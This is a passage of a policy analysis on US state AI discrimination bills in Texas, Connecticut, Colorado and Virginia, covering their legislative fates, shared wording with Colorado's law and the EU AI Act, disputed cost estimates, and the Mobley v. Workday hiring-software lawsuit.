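Capriglione came closest to answering the charge of copying when he described how he wrote HB 1709. At an event held by the Texas Public Policy Foundation, the conservative group that had worked on the bill with him, he described extensive local hearings on Texans' concerns about AI, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. Such hearings don't rule out borrowed text, however. He also hoped others would copy his bill, calling it a blueprint "that other states and nations can follow," according to Texas Scorecard's *Texas Lawmaker Proposes Measure to Regulate Artificial Intelligence Development*.

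Free-market and libertarian groups attacked Capriglione's original bill as a "blue-state model," even though it exempted small businesses, Pluribus News reported. On March 14, 2025, ten days before Youngkin's veto, Capriglione filed HB 149 under the same title. The new bill dropped the duty of care, the impact assessments and many of the notices. It kept a state AI council and a program for testing systems under relaxed rules, and put most of the remaining duties on government agencies.

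Texas's HB 149 bars private companies from developing or deploying AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, and a disparate impact is not enough to prove intent. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Texas Legislature Passes Comprehensive AI Bill* explains that the law does not protect employees or job applicants. The employer in the Denver example would therefore have no duty under it to the people its software ranked, even if the ranking were biased. The law firm said HB 149 was not a Colorado "copycat" and avoids the objection about conduct that is already illegal. Because the ban depends on intent, a company could break it without discriminating against anyone.

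The House passed HB 149 by 146 votes to 3, according to TCAI's *Revised version of Texas TRAIGA passes House, heads to Senate*. The Texas Public Policy Foundation praised the bill in *TPPF Celebrates Passage of HB 149 Out of the Texas House*, crediting years of work by Capriglione and "hundreds of stakeholders." Governor Greg Abbott signed the bill on June 22, and it took effect on January 1, 2026.

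Capriglione said that Colorado regulated high-risk uses of AI, while Texas targeted harm from its misuse, according to IAPP's *Governor signs Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*. He gave the example of an insurer whose AI tool wrongly denied coverage to 5,000 homeowners and could owe a penalty for each denial. The law Texas passed is less strict than this example suggests, because its discrimination ban exempts insurers subject to certain laws on unfair practices, and companies get 60 days to fix a violation before the attorney general can sue.

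### Connecticut: two years of concessions

Maroney's toughest opponents were in his own party. Lamont said that existing discrimination law already covered AI, and he introduced a rival bill that would have made this explicit and created a fund for AI investment. On the morning of May 14, 2025, Maroney announced that SB 2 would no longer require companies to take steps against discrimination. Instead, it would protect companies from punitive damages if they followed a recognized governance framework. This was close to the Yankee Institute's idea of rewarding good practice, but it still met too much resistance, and Maroney removed both sections on algorithmic discrimination hours before the vote that night.

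The remaining bill required companies to tell people when AI was making a consequential decision about them. It also criminalized sharing AI-generated intimate images without consent and funded training in AI skills. Maroney told Pluribus News he was disappointed that he had not built "a bigger coalition" for the parts he had cut. The Senate passed the bill with Republican support.

The House never voted on the bill because Lamont still threatened a veto. Legislators enacted the bill's new crime and some education funding separately, according to the Hartford Business Journal's *What are the new AI laws in Connecticut?*. Removing the impact assessments had not been enough to win Lamont over, which suggests their cost was only part of his objection. On the day of the Senate vote, he was still worried about "a patchwork quilt of regulations."

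A year later, Maroney reached an agreement with Governor Ned Lamont. The two wrote the 2026 legislation with Attorney General William Tong, according to *Governor Lamont Signs Legislation Establishing Youth Online Safety Protections* (Office of Governor Ned Lamont, 2026). The bill, SB 5, passed the Senate 32 to 4 and the House 131 to 17, CT Mirror reported. Lamont signed it in late May.

SB 5 also deals with young people's use of social media, AI companions and synthetic media. According to Marmor, Serafino and Sisto (2026), its employment rules require disclosure but no risk assessments, and they do not address algorithmic discrimination. Under SB 5, for example, an employer that uses ranking software will have to disclose it but will not have to check whether the ranking is biased. The rules apply to systems that employers deploy from October 1, 2027.

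### Colorado: the original gives way

Rodriguez had already passed his bill, so he spent the next two years negotiating over how much of it to keep. Legislators and businesses failed to agree on changes in the regular 2025 session or a later special session, and the legislature moved the start date from February to June 30, 2026. Governor Jared Polis then brought together technology companies and consumer advocates to seek a compromise. On March 17, 2026, he released a draft that replaced the law's main duties with requirements for disclosure, recordkeeping and consumer notices, according to Inside Global Tech's *Colorado Officials Push to Repeal and Replace the Colorado AI Act* (2026).

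Elon Musk's company xAI sued on April 9 to block the Colorado AI Act, and the Justice Department joined the case against the law two weeks later. Colorado's attorney general agreed the same day to pause enforcement, and the court blocked it three days later, according to Jung's *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (2026).

Polis signed the replacement, SB 26-189, on May 14. It covers "automated decision-making technology" that materially influences a consequential decision. It drops the requirements for risk management programs and annual impact assessments, which *Colorado Governor Signs SB 189, Significantly Amending the State's AI Law* (Marmor, Serafino and Sisto, 2026) counts among the old law's most burdensome. People keep the right to receive notice and to correct wrong personal data. Rodriguez, the main sponsor, said the new version protected consumers without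 being "onerous" for developers or businesses that use AI, according to Axios' *Colorado lawmakers introduce new AI rules*.

Federal pressure can explain only part of this, because efforts to change the law began first. Polis asked for changes when he signed the original law in 2024, and legislators had delayed it before Trump issued his order. The lawsuit came after Polis's draft. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) links the change to wider concern about overregulation and cites the EU's agreement to delay its AI Act, but the EU reached that agreement in May, too late to have shaped the draft. Federal pressure probably made it riskier to keep the old law, and the sponsors argued that repeal would make the lawsuit moot.

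The new law takes effect on January 1, 2027, unless xAI's challenge delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). Polis offered it as "a model for the rest of the country," according to The Center Square's *Colorado governor signs AI, jobs legislation* (2026).

### The working group after February 2025

The working group's members united against the proposed federal moratorium and looked for Republican support for their open letter opposing it. Maldonado told Privacy Daily that the proposal looked like part of a concerted industry effort to stop state AI bills.

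All seven Democratic legislators on the steering committee signed the May 14 article against the moratorium, but none of its three Republicans did. Capriglione opposed the moratorium separately, telling the IAPP that it was both too vague and too prescriptive and would lead to "thousands of court cases." MLex reported that Maldonado also signed a letter to Congress from lawmakers in all 50 states. After the Senate dropped the moratorium, Maroney called Trump's order "a major step in the wrong direction" in the Connecticut Senate Democrats' *Maroney, Looney & Duff Oppose Trump Executive Order* (2025).

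The group seems to have a new organizer, Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy. According to AI CERTs, a certification vendor, the center took over the meetings and held its first State AI Policy Forum on September 25, 2025, and Maroney still led the steering committee. It is unclear whether the group still coordinates bills.

Other legislators led the next large campaign against preemption. In June 2026, 104 Democrats, 98 Republicans and one independent signed a letter opposing a new federal proposal to override state laws on AI models. State Senator Michael Moore, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Louis Blessing, an Ohio Republican, organized the letter with the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, according to *203 Legislators Announce Opposition to Proposed AI Regulation Moratorium Policy*, from Moore's office. The signatories said the state laws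 at risk included those against AI that discriminates against workers or homebuyers.

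## Testing the claims about copying, cost and existing law

Anyone can check the claims about copying against the bills' published texts. The bills' cost is harder to judge because the Colorado AI Act never took effect in its original form, and the Virginia, Connecticut and first Texas bills never became law with their main duties intact.

### Wording the bills shared

The clearest match is the developer's duty of care. As enacted, the Colorado AI Act (Colorado General Assembly, *Consumer Protections in Interactions with Artificial Intelligence Systems*, 2024) requires a developer to use reasonable care to guard consumers against "known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination" when customers put its system to its "intended and contracted uses." The committee version of Connecticut's SB 2 (Connecticut General Assembly, *An Act Concerning Artificial Intelligence*, 2025)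 repeats Colorado's sentence word for word, and so does the Texas bill that Capriglione filed. Virginia's final bill has "a reasonable duty of care" instead of "reasonable care" but is otherwise almost identical.

The definitions of algorithmic discrimination are nearly as close, except in Texas.

| | Colorado AI Act | Virginia HB 2094, final | Connecticut SB 2, committee version | Texas HB 1709, as filed |
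|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core of the definition | Unlawful differential treatment or impact | Same | Same | Unlawful discrimination against a protected class |
| Protected groups | 12 listed, plus any others the law protects | Colorado's 12 and sexual orientation, plus any others | No list; any group the law protects | No list; any group the law protects |
| What does not count | Self-testing; widening a pool of applicants to increase diversity; private clubs | Same three | Same three | Self-testing |
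| Developer's duty | Reasonable care | "Reasonable duty of care" | Same as Colorado | Same as Colorado |

The exception for private clubs is better evidence of copying than the duty of care. Lawyers in several states might independently have chosen a reasonable-care standard, but few people writing an AI law from scratch would have thought to exempt private clubs.

An earlier Texas draft was closer to Colorado's law than the filed bill was. Capriglione, in *Texas Responsible AI Governance Act*, used Colorado's definition almost word for word but left out two protected groups, people with limited English and people protected on grounds of reproductive health. The draft also replaced "substantial factor" with "contributing factor." But "substantial factor" still appeared, undefined, in a passage about the developer's report that closely follows Colorado's. This looks like a leftover from editing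 an existing text.

Some of the language the bills shared did not come from Colorado, whose law has no duties for distributors. The Texas draft and Virginia's bill, as Maldonado introduced it in January 2025, used almost the same sentence to require a distributor that "considers or has reason to consider" a system non-compliant to withdraw, disable or recall it immediately. Virginia's legislators later dropped distributors from the bill. They also added a duty of care for developers, which brought the bill closer to Colorado's law, though it became narrower in other respects.

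The critics were right that the bills shared text, and some supporters said so too. *Victory in Virginia*, an article that welcomed the passage of HB 2094, called it "modeled after the Colorado AI Act." But readers cannot tell from the matching words who wrote them, because the result would look the same whether a legislator copied Colorado's published law, received a draft from a colleague in the working group, or accepted a lobbyist's amendment. Colorado itself took the phrase "substantial factor" from Connecticut. The texts are consistent with Capriglione's account of local hearings and with Polonetsky's denial that the Future of Privacy Forum worked on the Texas bill, but they prove neither.

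### How European were they?

In Hyperdimensional, Ball compared passages from the EU AI Act with passages from Virginia's bill. The passages on impact assessments are similar mostly in their general idea. The EU requires a deployer to state which groups of people a system is likely to affect, how long and how often it will run, and who will oversee it. Virginia's assessment covered the system's purpose, its foreseeable risks of discrimination, its data and how the deployer monitors it. Ball conceded that the two lists differ.

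The other pair is much stronger evidence. The EU exempts a system from high-risk status if its purpose is one of these:

- to perform a narrow procedural task
- to improve the result of a completed human activity
- to detect patterns in past decisions, or departures from them
- to prepare for an assessment that a person will make.

Virginia's bill had the same four exemptions in the same order and nearly the same words. Colorado's law has only the exemptions for procedural tasks and for detecting patterns, so at least two of Virginia's cannot have come from it.

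However, Virginia's bill borrowed these exemptions without the limits Europe put on them, which made it weaker than the European law on this point. According to the European Commission's *Article 6*, software that detects patterns must not replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review. A system on the EU's list of high-risk uses also stays high-risk, whatever its purpose, if it profiles people by automatically evaluating their personal characteristics. Software that ranks job applicants would normally do that. In Virginia, its vendor could have argued that the software was exempt because a ranking only prepares for the recruiter's decision.

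The other bills borrowed from Europe too. Connecticut's bill gives sorting incoming documents into categories and finding duplicate applications as examples of narrow tasks, and both examples also appear in the preamble to the EU AI Act. Capriglione, a Republican, borrowed at least as much as his Democratic colleagues did. His Texas bill, HB 1709, treated a distributor or deployer as a developer if it put its own name or trademark on a high-risk system, substantially modified one, or changed a system's purpose so that it became high-risk, and the EU has a similar rule.

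CSIS's *After the Virginia AI Bill Was Vetoed* gives the most detailed rebuttal of the charge that the bills copy European law. In it, Laura Caroli of the think tank's AI center compares HB 2094 with the EU AI Act. Caroli traces the definition of an AI system in both texts to the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, which first approved it in 2019 with the support of the first Trump administration. Virginia and Colorado left out the OECD's sentence about systems varying in autonomy and adaptiveness. Caroli thinks this omission could have brought decades-old software under the bills, including simple prediction tools that the EU might exclude. The concern applies more to Colorado than to Virginia, whose definition covered only systems based on machine learning.

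Caroli also found borrowing that Ball had not mentioned. Virginia's rule on labeling AI-generated content closely follows the EU's, including its special treatment of artistic works and its exceptions for standard editing and law enforcement. The phrase "legal or similarly significant effect," which is central to the definition of a consequential decision, resembles the wording of the EU's 2016 privacy regulation. The phrase could have come to these bills through Colorado's privacy law, which already used similar words. This supports Ball's account that European ideas reached the states through privacy law.

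But HB 2094 imposed far lighter duties than the EU AI Act. It had about 6,000 words, while the EU Act has almost 90,000. By Caroli's count, the EU Act has nine requirements for each high-risk system and ten further obligations for the company that provides it. Virginia's bill had two obligations for developers. Under the EU Act, a company with ten high-risk systems would have to ensure that each one met technical rules, such as those on accuracy, cybersecurity and logging. Virginia's bill covered the company's conduct but not how it built the product.

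Enforcement differed just as much. European authorities can inspect a company without warning, take a system off the market, and impose fines of up to €15 million for breaking the high-risk rules. Virginia's attorney general could seek up to $1,000 for a violation, or $10,000 for a willful one. Each violation counted separately. If a court treated every missing notice as a separate violation, a lender that willfully failed to notify 199 people could owe $1.99 million.

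Both sides can be right about Europe, because a bill can borrow European text without imposing the same burden. Most of the borrowed text is definitions and exemptions, which determine what a law covers, while the burden depends mainly on what the law requires. Some of the borrowing even helped business. Under Virginia's bill, for example, a company that followed a recognized industry standard would be presumed to comply with the related requirements. The EU AI Act also uses standards in this way, but the one Virginia named, ISO/IEC 42001, would cover at most part of one European obligation.

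Some companies wanted more European wording. The Business Software Alliance asked Connecticut to align SB 2's rules for general-purpose AI with the EU's, according to the Connecticut General Assembly's report on the February hearing. A company that already has to comply with the EU's rules saves money if an American state requires the same documents.

Caroli's comparison also gives the free-market critics some support. The EU puts most of its duties on the companies that build AI, but Virginia put more on those that use it, which are often smaller and know less about the technology. She gave the hypothetical example of a public school working through a highly technical 50-page standard. Virginia's bill did not apply to government bodies such as public schools, but it would have applied to a small private college.

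Ball was wrong when he wrote in February 2025 that Virginia's bill let anyone sue, a claim that added to his case that the American laws could be worse than Europe's. The version introduced in January, five weeks before his essay, gave the attorney general exclusive authority to enforce it and ruled out private suits, as did the General Assembly's final text.

### What the bills might have cost

The most quoted estimates of total cost come from the Chamber of Progress, which opposed both bills. It put the cost at nearly $30 million for Virginia and about $224 million for Connecticut. That is a little over $3 per resident in Virginia and about $60 in Connecticut, which has fewer than half as many people.

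The bills were too similar to easily explain a gap that large. Connecticut's had a looser test for when AI is a substantial factor, and it added duties for makers of general-purpose models. These differences might account for part of the gap, but the rest probably reflects what the association chose to count. To use either figure, a legislator would need to know how many companies it covers, whether they would pay once or every year, and how much of the work they already do. Testing the critics' main economic claim, that small firms would suffer most, would also require breaking the totals down by firm size.

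Ball relied instead on an estimate by the Centre for European Policy Studies, a Brussels think tank, that the EU AI Act could add as much as 17 percent to what a company spends on AI. He gave 5 to 15 percent as the more usual range. Because the state bills resembled the European law, he thought the same percentages could serve as a rough guide to their cost.

That inference is weak. The percentages were estimated for a law that imposes many more duties, mainly on the companies that build AI systems. The EU's heaviest requirements also apply only to high-risk systems, so it makes most sense to apply the percentage only to spending on those systems. If a company spends $1 million a year on AI, including $100,000 on hiring software, 17 percent of the hiring software spending is $17,000, while 17 percent of the whole budget is $170,000. But Ball pointed out that the estimate was made before ChatGPT,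 when most AI systems had one narrow purpose. An employee can now use the same general chatbot to screen both résumés and tenants, which could raise the number of uses that a company has to assess.

Witnesses in Connecticut disagreed just as much. Yale New Haven Health, a hospital system, thought SB 2 would reach "practically every use of AI in healthcare" and make the technology impossible to apply. LeadingAge Connecticut, which represents providers of care for older people, welcomed the bill's exemption for organizations covered by federal health privacy law. Matthew Wallace, who runs the small company VRSim, said the bill kept extra costs low by requiring tests only for bias. None of the three gave a figure in the committee's summary.

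The copying that the critics disliked would have reduced some costs. All four texts let a deployer reuse an impact assessment completed for another law if it was reasonably similar in scope and effect. So a lender in several states could have written one assessment and filed it in each. The lender would still have needed legal advice on whether its software was covered, because the states defined "substantial factor" differently.

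Evidence of benefits is equally scarce. Ball cited a Washington Post survey of police departments that found eight false arrests caused by faulty facial recognition, and said police had made thousands of arrests without such errors. Eight is probably an undercount, since a suspect may never learn that software was involved. The example also has little bearing on these bills, which dealt mainly with private companies' decisions about jobs, loans and housing.

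Nobody could measure what the original Colorado law cost or how much discrimination it prevented, because the state replaced it before any company had to obey it. New York City's law on hiring software has been in force since 2023, but so few employers complied that it is a poor test of the costs or benefits. Neither the critics nor the sponsors can therefore show whether the Colorado law's cost would have exceeded its benefit.

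### What existing law reaches

A lawsuit against Workday, the software company that supported SB 2's framework, is the best test of whether existing law is enough. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs with companies that used Workday's software and was rejected every time. He sued in federal court in California in 2023, claiming the software discriminated by race, age and disability. Workday denies this and says its customers make the hiring decisions.

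Mobley sued under existing federal civil rights statutes, the newest of which dates from 1990, and in July 2024 Judge Rita Lin let much of his case go ahead. She held that Workday could be liable as the employers' agent if they had delegated the screening of applicants to it. She dismissed his claim of intentional discrimination but allowed his claims of disparate impact, which allege that a practice puts a protected group at a disadvantage, even if nobody intended it. In May 2025 she let the age claim proceed on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over. She did not decide in either ruling whether the software discriminates.

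The case supports Thierer's premise that discrimination law applies whatever tool a company uses. That law even covers the tool's developer, which many people had assumed would require a new statute.

But it also shows how little a rejected applicant can find out. Mobley did not know whether or how the software had scored him. Part of his evidence was that he had applied for one job at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection email at 1:50 a.m., when a recruiter was unlikely to be reading applications. Most applicants would not sue on evidence like that, and few lawyers would take the case.

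He would have learned much more under the original Colorado law, which would have required the employer to tell him about the software and explain its part in his rejection. Connecticut's committee version would also have let him examine his own data. Virginia's final bill might have given him nothing, because it may not have covered job applicants.

Even Colorado's law would not have given him the evidence he most needed. To prove disparate impact, he has to show how the software treated older applicants compared with younger ones, and an explanation of one rejection would not show that. An impact assessment might, but companies would have kept theirs private unless the attorney general asked for them. An earlier substitute for Virginia's HB 2094 would have made deployers publish the results of their latest assessment, but the House did not adopt it, and the final bill had no such requirement.

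The assessments could still have helped people like Mobley indirectly. Colorado, Connecticut and Texas would have required deployers to keep the assessments for at least three years after last using a system, and someone suing under civil rights law could have asked a court to order their release. A company that tested its software honestly might therefore have created evidence against itself. This partly supports the R Street Institute's worry about litigation, even though the bills did not let individuals sue.

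The critics' argument that the bills duplicated existing law is stronger for loans than for jobs. Federal law has required lenders since the 1970s to give rejected applicants the main reasons for the decision, but most employers have no such duty. The bills' requirement to explain decisions would therefore have changed less in lending.

Connecticut officials disagreed about whether existing law was enough. Daniel O'Keefe, the state's commissioner of economic and community development, told the committee that SB 2's anti-discrimination rules were unnecessary and might drive companies away. Tanya Hughes, who heads the state commission that enforces civil rights law, strongly supported the bill. She argued that AI systems learn from data shaped by past discrimination, so preventing unintended bias takes consistent oversight. Her view deserves particular weight on this point because her agency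 already has the powers that the critics considered sufficient.

How those powers are used also depends on who holds them. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing the disparate impact rules that Mobley's case depends on. He can still sue, but applicants who cannot afford a lawyer now have less chance of federal help.
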